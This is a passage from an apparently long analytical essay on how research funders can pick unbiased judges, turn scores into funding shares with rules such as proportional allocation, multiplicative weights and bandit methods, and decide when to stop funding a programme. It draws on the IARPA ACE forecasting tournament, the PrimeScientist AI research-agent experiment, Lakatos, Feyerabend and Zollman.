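Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges (10/5.5). If each judge is typically wrong by 10 points, the average of ten independent judges is typically wrong by about 3, but the average of these ten is typically wrong by more than 7.

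| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges, however many the funder adds. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges count as no more than two independent ones.

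Choosing judges from both camps is much more effective than choosing them all from one. Suppose judges' errors correlate at 0.5 within each camp but are uncorrelated between camps. One judge from each camp is then equivalent to two independent judges, which is slightly better than ten judges from camp A. Five from each camp are equivalent to 3.3 independent judges.

Outsiders can help even if they are less accurate than insiders. Suppose the funder adds two people from outside the field to its ten judges from A. The outsiders' errors are typically 40 percent larger than an insider's but are unrelated to anyone else's. If the funder averages each group's judgments separately and gives the two averages equal weight, the effective number of judges rises from 1.8 to 2.6. Giving all twelve people equal votes raises it to about 2.4.

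This calculation does not account for favouritism. If all ten judges add 10 points to A's score because they favour it, the average will be 10 points too high, and adding another ninety such judges will not change that.

The funder also can't learn ρ from how often its judges agree alone, since they may agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Disagreement doesn't guarantee independence either. Boudreau and colleagues report that reviewers of grant applications usually agree very little, sometimes barely more than by chance. Averaging their scores removes much of that scatter but leaves any smaller error they all share.

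A funder can look for shared errors by planting mistakes in a piece of work and giving it to judges from both camps. Editors of medical journals have planted mistakes in manuscripts to test their reviewers. If A's judges all miss the same mistakes and B's judges find them, the funder has found a shared error that it could not have found by adding more judges from A.

Discussion can make judges less independent. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities could change their scores after seeing other scores. They were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. It made no measurable difference whether the other scores came from people in a similar field. One hostile judge who speaks first could therefore pull down the whole panel's scores. The funder should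 collect every score before the meeting, as a forecasting tournament does, and keep the originals even if judges later revise them.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each camp | Favouritism, and blind spots that belong to one camp | Unequal partiality, and mistakes both camps make | Deadlock, and disputes about who belongs to which camp |
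| Outside test body | Favouritism | Errors in the test, which affect every programme | Building and updating the test |
| Blinded scoring | Favouritism towards known people | Favouritism towards a recognisable approach | Loss of useful context |
| Scores with and without a camp's own votes | Shows how far the ranking depends on them | Differences in how strictly the camps mark | Loss of the best-informed opinions if the funder discards them |
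| Published disagreement | Stops an average from hiding a split | The split itself | Less candour, and pressure on judges |

For two programmes, the best starting point is to choose an equal number of judges from each. If the numbers depended on the size of the camps, the larger camp would control the result. Equal numbers are harder to arrange when there are five programmes, or when researchers do not fit neatly into any of them. The judges may also split evenly, in which case the funder can leave the programmes' shares of funding unchanged and pay for an agreed test.

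An outside test body works well when there is a right answer to check. In DARPA's speech tests, the standards bureau had no recogniser in the competition, so it had no reason to favour BBN or CMU. Where no such test exists, the funder can bring in outsiders to check part of the work, such as the statistics.

Boudreau describes a trial of this kind at three medical journals, which randomly divided 400 submitted reviews of existing research into two groups. Both groups went to the usual referees, but for one group the editors also invited a specialist librarian to referee each paper. The journals were 13.8 percentage points more likely to reject papers in the librarian group at the first decision. Among the papers that were revised and resubmitted, the quality of reporting did not differ detectably between the groups, although the higher rejection rate in the librarian group makes that comparison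 hard to interpret. Suitable librarians were scarce, and for some papers the editors had to send eight or more invitations. A small field that relies on the same few neutral specialists will have similar trouble.

Hiding authors' names from reviewers (blinding) is easy, and Boudreau counts about 18 experiments on it. It changes how reviewers behave, but not always in the same direction. In one trial with 127 manuscripts, editors rated the quality of blinded reviews at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for unblinded reviews. The blinded reviewers were more critical of the methods, but their publication recommendations were no different. About a quarter of them identified the authors.

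For rival programmes, blinding has a bigger weakness, because the approach itself reveals the camp. A judge can still tell a paper on integrated information theory from one on the global workspace after the names are removed. Blinding is more useful for results that both camps can put in the same form. If each camp submits its predictions as plain statements about what an instrument will record, a judge can check them without knowing which theory they came from.

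The funder may prefer to let everyone vote, then check how the result changes when it excludes each camp's votes on its own programme. This check can mislead if one camp's judges are stricter than the other's. Suppose A's judges give A 80 and B 60, while B's judges give A 50 and B 70. With equal numbers of judges, the two programmes tie at 65. If the funder counts only the opposing camp's votes, B leads by 60 to 50, but only because B's judges give 60 on average and A's judges give 70.

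Subtracting each group's average from its scores removes this difference. A's judges then put B 10 points below their average, B's judges put A 10 points below theirs, and the programmes tie again. With only two programmes and equal numbers of judges, this correction always gives the same lead as counting everyone's votes, so leaving out each camp's votes on its own programme adds nothing. Leaving them out becomes useful when a third group of judges scores both A and B. If that group puts A clearly ahead and the opposing camp's corrected scores do too, the funder has a much better reason to move money to A than the enthusiasm of A's own camp.

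Whatever panel it chooses, the funder should publish the scores from each camp's judges as well as the overall average. Two programmes can both average 65, one with every judge scoring it about 65 and the other with half the judges giving it 90 and half giving it 40. The first is probably mediocre, while the second might be excellent or worthless. Boudreau argues that disagreement near the edge of what is known often reflects differences in expertise rather than random error, and that peer review is better at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Both are reasons not to move 10 units of funding over a small difference in averages.

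In a small field, a judge who publicly criticises his or her own camp may later need its members as referees or employers. Those criticisms are likely to be the most reliable opinions the funder gets, so it should protect the judges by publishing only totals for each camp, without names. If a camp has only two or three people on the panel, the totals may still identify them, and the funder may have to wait several rounds before publishing.

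## Turning scores into money

Suppose both camps have accepted a test and the funder trusts its judges. In the first round, A passes 4 of 10 tests and B passes 5. The funder has given each programme 50 units until now and has 100 to divide in the next round. It still needs an allocation rule, and depending on which it chooses, B could get anything from 52 units to all 100.

### Six rules and one set of scores

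The simplest rule is winner takes all. B has the higher score, so it gets all 100 units. The size of the lead makes no difference, so B would get the same amount if it had passed every test and A had passed none.

Under a proportional rule, each programme's share is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. B gets 5/(4 + 5), or about 56 percent. The shares depend on which questions the funder counts. If the test had included ten more questions so easy that both programmes passed them all, the scores would be 14 and 15, and B's share would fall to 52 percent, although the funder would have learned nothing new about either programme.

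Elimination suits a longer list of programmes. The funder drops the lowest scorer after each round and divides the money equally among the rest. If there are four programmes at the start, each remaining programme gets 25 units, then about 33, then 50, until the last one gets all 100. With only A and B, elimination gives the same result as winner takes all.

When scores are noisy, dropping programmes one at a time is only slightly safer than picking a winner after the first round. Suppose one of four programmes passes half its tests in the long run and the others pass 40 percent. If every surviving programme takes ten new tests each round, the best programme is the last one left about 49 percent of the time. A funder that kept only the top scorer after the first ten tests would choose the best programme about 43 percent of the time.

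With multiplicative weights, the funder adjusts the old shares instead of replacing them. It multiplies each share by a factor that grows with the programme's score, then scales the results to add up to 100:

New share ∝ old share × e^(η × score)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly the funder reacts to the scores. With η = 1 and pass rates as scores, A's 50 units become 50 × e^0.4 = 74.6 and B's become 50 × e^0.5 = 82.4. After both are scaled to total 100, B has about 52 units. With η = 10, it would have 73. The starting split also matters. If A had begun with 63 units and B with 37, a learning rate of 1 would have raised B only to 39.

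Multiplicative weights have a guarantee that holds for any scores between 0 and 1, even ones an opponent chooses to mislead the funder. If the funder starts with equal shares and chooses a learning rate to suit the number of rounds, T, the average score of the N programmes, weighted by their shares, falls short of the best single programme's score by no more than √(ln N / 2T) a round on average. With two programmes, the limit is 0.06 over 100 rounds but 0.26 over five. A funder with three-year rounds would need 15 years to get even the weaker guarantee.

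Bandit rules are named after slot machines, which are nicknamed "one-armed bandits". A gambler wants to play the machine that pays best, but has to play the others to find out which one it is. A bandit rule balances choosing the option that has done best so far against learning more about the others.

One such rule is Thompson sampling. The funder starts with a belief about each programme's long-run pass rate. If it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior), then after these tests its belief about A is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 7, which are A's passes plus one and its failures plus one. B's parameters are both 6. The funder draws a random pass rate from each distribution and gives the next grant to the programme with the higher draw. B has the higher draw about 67 percent of the time, which is also the probability, given the funder's beliefs, that B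 is the better programme. If the funder makes many small grants, or sets the shares to match that probability, B gets about 67 units.

Another bandit rule uses upper confidence bounds. The funder adds a bonus to each programme's pass rate, and the bonus is larger for programmes it has tested less:

Upper bound = pass rate + √(2 ln n / m)

In this formula, n is the total number of tests taken by all the programmes and m is the number taken by this one. After ten tests each, the bonus is 0.77 for both, so B leads by 1.27 to 1.17 and gets the next grant. These totals can exceed 1, although a pass rate can't, but the funder uses them only for comparison. Suppose B then passes its next two tests and fails the two after that. Its pass rate is still 50 percent, but its bonus has shrunk to 0.67. A now leads by 1.20 to 1.17 and gets the next grant because the funder knows less about it.

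| Rule | B's share after 4 and 5 passes out of 10 | B's share after 40 and 50 passes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100% | 100% |
| Elimination | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional | 56% | 56% |
| Multiplicative weights, η = 1 | 52% | 52% |
| Thompson sampling | 67% on average | 92% on average |
| Upper confidence bounds | The next grant | The next grant |

Thompson sampling is the only rule that divides the money and also gives B more when ten times as many tests confirm the same gap. A funder that prefers the proportional rule can account for the amount of evidence by waiting to move money until the gap is statistically significant.

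### When the better programme scores lower

Suppose that in the long run A would pass 50 percent of its tests and B 40 percent. Ten tests each are too few to show reliably that A is better, because B would lead about 25 percent of the time and tie about 16 percent. With 100 tests each, B would lead about 7 percent of the time and tie about 2 percent.

In this round, all the rules favour the wrong programme. A loses only 2 units under multiplicative weights, 17 under Thompson sampling, and all 50 under winner takes all.

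In a single round, a bolder rule sends more money to the better programme on average, which is a reason not to always choose the most cautious rule. Averaged over every score the programmes might have got in ten tests, A, the better programme, receives 67 percent of the money under winner takes all, if the funder splits the budget after a tie. It receives 62 percent under Thompson sampling, 56 percent under the proportional rule and 52 percent under multiplicative weights.

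But a funder that gives A nothing will get no more results from A, so it cannot discover its mistake. Under the other rules, A is tested again in the next round and has a chance to recover. The more rounds the funder expects to run, the more that chance is worth.

### Floors and caps

A floor guarantees a programme a minimum share whatever its score, which keeps it in the comparison. With a floor of 20 units, A would keep 20 even under winner takes all. A cap is a maximum share. With two programmes, a floor of 20 also caps each programme at 80, but a funder with five programmes may want to set the floor and the cap separately.

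The funder also has to decide when to apply the floor. It can calculate the shares first and then top up any programme that falls below 20, which leaves A's 44 units under the proportional rule unchanged. Or it can give each programme 20 units first and divide the other 60 in proportion to the scores, so that A gets 47 and B 53. Paying the floors first moves the shares closer together even when no programme would have fallen below 20, so the funder should say in advance which method it will use.

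A floor wastes money if it is too small for the programme to do anything useful. It also works slowly. If A and B take another ten tests each and the funder adds up the results, the chance that the worse programme leads only falls from 25 percent to about 21 percent. A funder whose tests are this noisy should keep the floor for several rounds or pay for longer tests.

### What happens when the proportional rule repeats

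Navascués and Budroni (2018), in *Theoretical research without projects*, worked out where the proportional rule leads if a funder applies it round after round. They proposed it for theorists, who cannot honestly explain in advance how they will prove a theorem, and called it the rule of three:

Next grant = total budget × the unit's output ÷ everyone's output

In the model, a research unit can be one scientist or a whole institute. Each unit produces nothing without money, never produces less when it gets more, and gains less from each extra euro than from the one before. Under these assumptions, the funding shares settle where every unit has the same output per euro. The best division would equalise marginal returns instead, but Navascués and Budroni proved that this one always gives at least half the maximum output.

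A simple example comes close to that worst case. A theorist writes one paper however little money she gets, and a laboratory produces one paper per unit of money. With just under one unit to spend, the funder should give the theorist almost nothing and the laboratory the rest, for a total of nearly two papers. But the theorist always produces more papers per unit of money, so the rule gradually moves all the money to her, and the total falls to one.

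The loss is smaller for A and B with the credences (0.7 and 0.3) and success functions from the first allocation. If the funder could score each programme by its chance of solving the problem on its current budget, A's share would rise from 50 units to 70, 77 and 80 in successive rounds and settle at about 84. The chance that one of them succeeds would then be 0.78, compared with 0.83 at the best split. Kitcher's prize-seeking scientists reach almost the same division as this funder, because they too respond to average rather than marginal returns.

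To illustrate the model, Navascués and Budroni took six Austrian physicists and mathematicians who had won grants of up to €1.2 million. They compared how many papers each published before and after the award to estimate how output rose with money. By these estimates, equal grants would produce 184 papers, the rule of three 213 and the best division 225. They stress that paper counts are a terrible measure of productivity, and they had only two data points per person.

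A simulation then added random noise to the output. The rule of three took three rounds, or 12 years with four-year grants, to get average output above 90 percent of the maximum. The simulation also tested a rule that estimates marginal returns from how much a unit's output changed when its funding changed. That rule is better when output is steady, but even low noise put the rule of three slightly ahead after five or six rounds. When a researcher whose grant barely changed has a very good year, the marginal estimate is absurd because it divides a large change in output by a tiny change in money.

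Output fell much further short under a rule that multiplies each programme's output by its previous funding. Navascués and Budroni think this resembles the way grant panels favour people who have held grants before. Suppose two identical programmes start with 55 and 45 units of funding, and output rises with the square root of money. After five rounds, the larger one would have 82 units under this rule, whereas the two would have almost equal funding under the rule of three.

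Researchers might try to cheat the rule of three by holding back results and reporting them all at once. Suppose a scientist normally gets 100 units a round and produces 10 results, again with output rising with the square root of money. He reports only 5, so his next grant is 50 and he produces about 7 more. He then reports all 12 and gets 121. His grants stay slightly above 100 for a few rounds, but he still ends up about 10 units behind where he would have been if he had reported honestly, because he lost more output in the round with the small grant than he gained in the rounds with larger ones. He also risks losing credit if someone else publishes first.

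The proof that this kind of cheating never benefits the cheater assumes a large community with stable shares and researchers whose productivity does not vary by chance. It does not cover researchers who influence the evaluators or form a coalition. With only two programmes, A and B, each camp is large enough to affect the total and has an obvious interest in the evaluation, so the proof gives their funder little assurance.

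### The ACE forecasting tournament

The clearest case of a funder allocating money by score is IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) invited teams to find better ways of combining many people's forecasts of world events. The contracts ran for one year, with options for three more. IARPA would base renewal partly on performance, and warned that it would not keep teams that made only minor improvements. Its targets required each team to be 20 percent more accurate than the simple average of a separate group's forecasts by the end of the first year, 35 percent by the end of the second and 50 percent by the end of the third.

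IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* lists five lead contractors: Applied Research Associates, Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. The Berkeley contract supported the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from the University of Pennsylvania.

Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to question them and combine their answers. All five worked on the same questions, about 100 a year, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Every day the teams sent their combined forecasts to an independent evaluator, who compared them with what happened. The evaluator used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

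Brier score = (p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = 2(p − o)²

The score is 2(p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, so someone who always says 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time averages 0.32. Always saying 50 percent scores 0.5. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, which removes one way of gaming the measure. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives 0.14 as the best individual score in the second year.

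The Good Judgment Project won easily, though accounts of its lead differ. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that it beat the average of a control group by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. According to the government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, its forecasts were about 70 percent better than the benchmark after two years, a larger improvement than those of the other four teams combined.

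These accounts are hard to reconcile. If "60 percent better" means a Brier score 60 percent lower, as Kokotajlo thinks, then the figures from Tetlock and colleagues imply that the other teams beat the control group by about a third. That would have met IARPA's first-year target and just missed its second-year target. But if the four teams' improvements added up to less than 70 percent, they averaged less than 18 percent, which is below both targets. The two accounts may use different control groups. In both, the lead was much larger than B's one extra pass in ten, and it came from about 200 questions.

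Mellers told Communications of the ACM that IARPA then suspended the contracts of the other four teams and funded hers for two more years. This was in effect a winner-takes-all allocation after two rounds. Conditions for it were unusually good because the teams had answered the same questions, the results had come within months, and accuracy seemed to last. Kokotajlo reports a correlation of 0.65 between individual forecasters' performance in one year and the next.

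### What IARPA gave up

IARPA lost less than it might have because the rival teams had already produced useful research. Tetlock and colleagues credit them with finding a way to tell which forecasters contribute to a team and which rely on their teammates, showing that combining forecasts works best after correcting for overconfidence and underconfidence, and proposing an alternative to the Brier score. They also warn against assuming that a tournament's winner contributes most to scientific knowledge.

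The scores also measured the teams' methods imperfectly. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* reports that four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10 percent of their forecasters' advantage over other teams' forecasters to better recruitment and retention. Their formula for combining forecasts made a larger difference, improving on a plain average by 35 percent. But a rival with a good formula and too few forecasters would have scored badly. IARPA could have checked for this by applying each team's formula to the same set of forecasts.

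George Mason's team had a different disadvantage. It had built DAGGRE, a prediction market in which people could bet on combinations of events, but IARPA's call for proposals had promised that the questions would not require such combinatorial methods, so the team got little credit for what its approach did best. MIRI's *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013) quotes the team's announcement that it would switch to science and technology to make better use of those methods. IARPA funded both DAGGRE and the new project, SciCast, according to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013). Moving a losing programme to a problem that suits it is a sensible alternative to closing it, if the funder has such a problem to offer.

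After the cut, the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, still tested some methods against each other by randomly assigning people to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets, with or without training. But the same researchers now designed the methods and ran the comparisons. The Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* describes a 2024 reanalysis by Hauenstein and colleagues, who objected that forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when. People in teams may therefore have looked more accurate partly because they made different choices. A rival team that survived the cut would have had good reason to look for such a problem earlier, though we can't know whether it would have found one.

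It is also unclear how much more the winner could do with the money. In the second year, the average forecasts of its best forecasters, the "superforecasters", had already beaten IARPA's target for the fourth year. Keeping one rival on a small budget would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly and provided an independent check. But it is hard to say that IARPA made the wrong choice without knowing what each team cost.

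### An experiment with AI research agents

IARPA made one large decision, which reveals little about how different rules would perform over many decisions. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules on an AI system that divides a fixed budget among research plans. One AI agent proposes plans and variations on them. Another carries out a chosen plan by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. An automatic test then scores the outcome from 0 to 1. Both agents draw on a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the units of text that language models read and write.

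PrimeScientist spreads its attempts widely at first and concentrates them as the budget runs out. It chooses among tested branches with probabilities proportional to:

(average score)^α, where α = 1 ÷ the fraction of the budget left, up to 10

If two branches average 0.4 and 0.5, the better one has a 56 percent chance of selection at the start, the same as under the proportional rule. The chance rises to 61 percent when half the budget remains and 90 percent when a tenth remains. This makes sense because information is less useful when little money is left to act on it. A funder with a fixed end date could do the same by favouring higher-scoring branches more strongly each round.

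Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three others on eight tasks, four in AI research and four in code optimisation. They changed only how the system selected plans.

| Rule | Average of the best scores on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Adaptive (PrimeScientist) | 0.598 |
| Greedy: always choose the highest-scoring branch | 0.563 |
| Exploring: upper confidence bounds applied to a tree | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.546 |

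The adaptive rule did best, but random choice did nearly as well as the greedy and exploring rules and was best or tied for best on three of the eight tasks. Each figure comes from only one run per task. In a smaller experiment with a cheaper model and six tasks, the researchers ran the adaptive rule three times and each alternative twice. The adaptive rule averaged 0.537, compared with 0.507 for a rule that always concentrated heavily on the leaders, 0.502 for random choice, and 0.452 for a rule with a moderate, fixed amount of concentration. On one task, the heavily concentrated rule's scores had a standard deviation of 0.196, several times the gap between its average and the adaptive rule's. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more runs to estimate small differences precisely.

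The experiment is weak evidence about human science. In the AI research tasks, the system had to rediscover established findings, so the evaluators could score an answer against a known result within one search. The same agent carried out every plan, which removed differences in talent and equipment. The system could also set a branch aside and return to it later without losing anything. A human team that goes without money for three years loses its staff, so a funder has more reason to keep funding weak programmes than the AI system had to keep pursuing weak branches.

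### Where research breaks the assumptions

Bandit rules work well for choosing between two versions of a web page, because a company can get thousands of results in a day. ACE provided about 100 questions a year, which was enough to separate the teams by performance. A research funder may get only one or two informative results per programme in a three-year round, or none from a slow programme. With so little feedback, the choice between Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds hardly matters, and the funder would gain more from finding a quicker test.

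The standard rules also assume that each programme has a fixed pay-off for the funder to discover. But research programmes improve as their members learn and decline as they run out of good problems. Suppose B has passed 50 of 100 tests but now passes only 30 percent. After 20 more tests, its overall pass rate would still be 47 percent. The funder can count recent tests more heavily, but its estimate then depends on fewer results and is more affected by noise.

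A programme's results may also depend on its past funding, an effect Navascués and Budroni admit their model leaves out. If B needs several years of steady funding before it can pass the harder tests, cutting its budget after a bad round makes another bad round more likely. The funder could then mistake the effect of its own cut for confirmation that the cut was right.

Finally, A and B cannot both be right, so a test of one is also evidence about the other. The usual bandit rules assume that it isn't. Suppose the funder knows that exactly one programme is right, that the right one passes 50 percent of its tests and that the wrong one passes 40 percent. It starts out thinking A and B equally likely to be right. If A then passes 4 tests out of 10 and B passes 5 out of 10, the probability that B is right is 60 percent. Thompson sampling with uniform priors gives 67 percent.

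Rival programmes can also affect each other's results by using their funding to hire each other's researchers. If programme A spends a larger budget on hiring B's best researchers, B's next score will probably fall even if its ideas are as good as before, and a funder that follows the scores would then cut B's budget again.

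## Deciding when to stop funding a programme

An allocation rule can shrink B's share for several rounds without anyone deciding to close it. Closure should be a separate decision, because B's researchers then find other work and the funder gets no more results that could show the closure was a mistake. IARPA dropped four of the five ACE teams after two years, but it had about 200 resolved questions on which to judge them. Most funders of rival programmes have much less evidence, and must often decide how to interpret a lack of results so far.

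### Lakatos and Feyerabend on giving up

Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its theories stop predicting anything new or if their new predictions keep failing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Marxism, which began with bold predictions, including that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When the predictions failed, Marxists devised explanations for the failures.

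Degeneration can be hard to notice when the researchers are busy. Lakatos thought it had happened to the research programme of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. Carnap solved some of the sub-problems he ran into, then ran into more, and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A funder that counted solved problems would have recorded steady progress. It would have done better to ask how many of those problems predated the programme.

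Lakatos held that failed predictions alone did not justify dropping a theory. Mercury's orbit contradicted Newton's theory of gravitation for decades, but in his view physicists had a reason to reject Newton's theory only once they had Einstein's. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones as the Earth moves round the Sun, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published.

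Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that a standard like this has practical force only with a time limit, since a programme that appears to be degenerating may be at the beginning of a long advance. Without a limit, nobody knows when to apply the standard, and it becomes what he called a "verbal ornament". But anyone who sets a limit can be asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

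Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. He argued that a scientist may rationally take the risk of staying with a degenerating programme "until it is overtaken by a rival and even after", as long as she admits its poor public record and does not deceive herself about the risk. But he also wrote that journal editors should refuse her papers and that "research foundations, too, should refuse money."

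According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos said that philosophers should appraise research programmes, not advise scientists or grant agencies. His remark that foundations should refuse money fits badly with this position because it is advice. Refusing money also leaves scientists in expensive fields little practical freedom to stay with a programme, since laboratory work, unlike theory, cannot continue without a budget. The encyclopedia finds no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as still open.

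A funder should stop waiting for a programme to improve when the money would do more good elsewhere. Lakatos had no such rule. The funder can apply it without calling anyone irrational. Laudan similarly distinguished between accepting a research tradition and pursuing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems but pursue the one that is solving them fastest. By that standard, B's poor record over twenty years matters less to a funder than its current rate of progress.

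The funder may still misjudge that rate. In 1974 Urbach, a follower of Lakatos, argued with Lakatos's encouragement that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores formed a degenerating programme, at least compared with hereditary explanations. In 1987 Flynn reported large rises in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. According to the encyclopedia, this put the environmental programme in the lead.

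Lakatos accepted that classing a programme as progressive or degenerating takes judgement and can be controversial, and he wanted such verdicts to be open to appeal. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, suggests adding a neutral category between the two, the stagnant programme. This would be useful to a funder, because researchers in a programme with no recent results may not have started making excuses for its failures. Reducing such a programme's budget would make more sense than closing it.

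### What barren years reveal

Suppose a good programme has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a result that outsiders can see, and a poor one has a 2 percent chance. The good programme then has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of producing no visible result in three years, and the poor one has a 94 percent chance (0.98³). Three years without a visible result therefore raise the odds that a programme is poor by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.94/0.73).

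| Barren years | Chance of this from a good programme | Chance of this from a poor programme | Shift in the odds towards "poor" | Chance that the programme is good, if it was 50% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 2.3 | 30% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 5.5 | 15% |

A good programme is five times as likely as a poor one to produce a success in a given year, so one visible success outweighs the evidence from almost nineteen years without any.

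If a funder started with equal numbers of good and poor programmes and closed any without results after three years, it would close 73 percent of the good ones, and 82 percent of the survivors would be good. If it waited ten years, it would close only 35 percent of the good ones, and 78 percent of the survivors would be good. The longer wait keeps more than twice as many good programmes and only slightly lowers their share among the survivors, but the funder has to pay for poor programmes for seven more years.

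Whether the funder should switch programmes also depends on how much is lost by switching. After three years without a visible result, the current programme has a 5.5 percent chance of producing one in the next year. An untried programme that the funder thinks equally likely to be good or poor has a 6 percent chance. If nothing were lost by switching, the funder should switch. But if the new team needs a year to set up, the funder gives up 5.5 percentage points in that year to gain half a point in each later year. Recovering the loss then takes almost eleven years.

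Intermediate results make a short trial worthwhile because they appear sooner than final success. Suppose a good programme has a 60 percent chance each year of reaching an intermediate result, and a poor one has a 20 percent chance. About 6 percent of good programmes and 51 percent of poor ones would then go three years without an intermediate result. That outcome lowers the odds that a programme is good by a factor of eight, so a funder that began at 50 percent should now put the chance at 11 percent. This works only if intermediate results are more common in programmes that eventually succeed.

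Outsiders may also fail to recognise a result. Azoulay and Li give the example of a heat-tolerant bacterium that government-funded scientists discovered in Yellowstone National Park and described in 1969. The research would have been easy to criticise as wasteful, and a review in 1972 would probably have counted the discovery as minor. In the 1980s, the bacterium became essential to the polymerase chain reaction, the method laboratories use to copy DNA.

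### When everyone gives up together

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a whole community can abandon the better option. His simulated scientists choose between two methods without knowing which succeeds more often. In each round, every scientist uses only the method she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

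Zollman compared communities in which every scientist sees all the others' results with communities in which each scientist sees results from only a few others. The fully connected communities agreed sooner, but were more likely to agree on the worse method. When the better method had a run of unlucky results, everyone saw them at once. After everyone had dropped the method, nobody was producing new results that could change their minds.

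Suppose the established method works 50 percent of the time and a new one works 60 percent of the time. Five teams each try the new method ten times. If they pool their 50 trials and drop the method when it has succeeded fewer than 25 times, they all abandon it about 6 percent of the time. If each team looks only at its own trials and drops the method after fewer than five successes, all five abandon it about once in 8,000 cases. But about 60 percent of the time, at least one of the separate teams wrongly gives up on the better method and does not hear that the others are doing well with it.

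Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a well-publicised study of biopsies from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach. This one result led most researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and most work on it stopped for nearly thirty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

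Stubbornness can also protect the better method. Feyerabend thought science needed both a supply of new ideas and tenacity, meaning that scientists keep developing ideas despite difficulties. In Zollman's simulations, scientists with strong initial beliefs kept both methods in use long enough for the community to test them properly. But strong beliefs combined with limited communication kept the community divided for too long.

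Later work suggests that the finding about communication is much less general. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, varied the size of the community, the number of trials in each round and the gap between the two methods. Limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, few trials and methods that were almost equally good. In other cases, it made little difference to accuracy and slowed everyone down. They concluded that reducing communication is poor advice for real scientists. Frey and Šešelja changed several of Zollman's other assumptions, including how scientists choose which theory to work on, and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on the details of the model.

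Rival research programmes may well be among the hard cases, because they often have few researchers and few decisive tests. Even so, a funder does not need to restrict communication. The harm in these models comes from everyone abandoning the better method, B. A funder can let all the teams share their results and still prevent this by paying some of them to continue with B. A single dominant funder has particular reason to do so, because if it closes B after an unlucky round, there may be nobody left to discover the error.

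### The evidence for patience

Researchers also change their behaviour when they know that a funder closes programmes quickly. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) examines this in a two-period model. A worker can use a familiar method with known prospects or try a new one that will probably fail but might prove much better. Manso shows that the best contract for encouraging the new method tolerates, or even rewards, early failure and pays for long-term success. The worker also needs job security and prompt feedback, so that she can return to the familiar method if the new one fails.

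Suppose the familiar method has a 50 percent chance of producing a result in each round. The new method has a 35 percent chance of working, in which case it produces a result every round. Otherwise it never produces one. A researcher with guaranteed funding for two rounds can expect 1 result from the familiar method, or 1.03 if she tries the new one and switches back after a failure. But if the funder ends her grant when the first round produces no result, she can expect 0.75 results from the familiar method and 0.70 from the new one. A researcher who wants as many results as possible will now avoid the new method, although it was slightly better under guaranteed funding.

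*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for this effect in biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. It was lenient at the first review, and when it did not renew an appointment, it phased out the scientist's funding over two years. NIH grants tended to be shorter, require a detailed plan, and be harder to renew after a failure.

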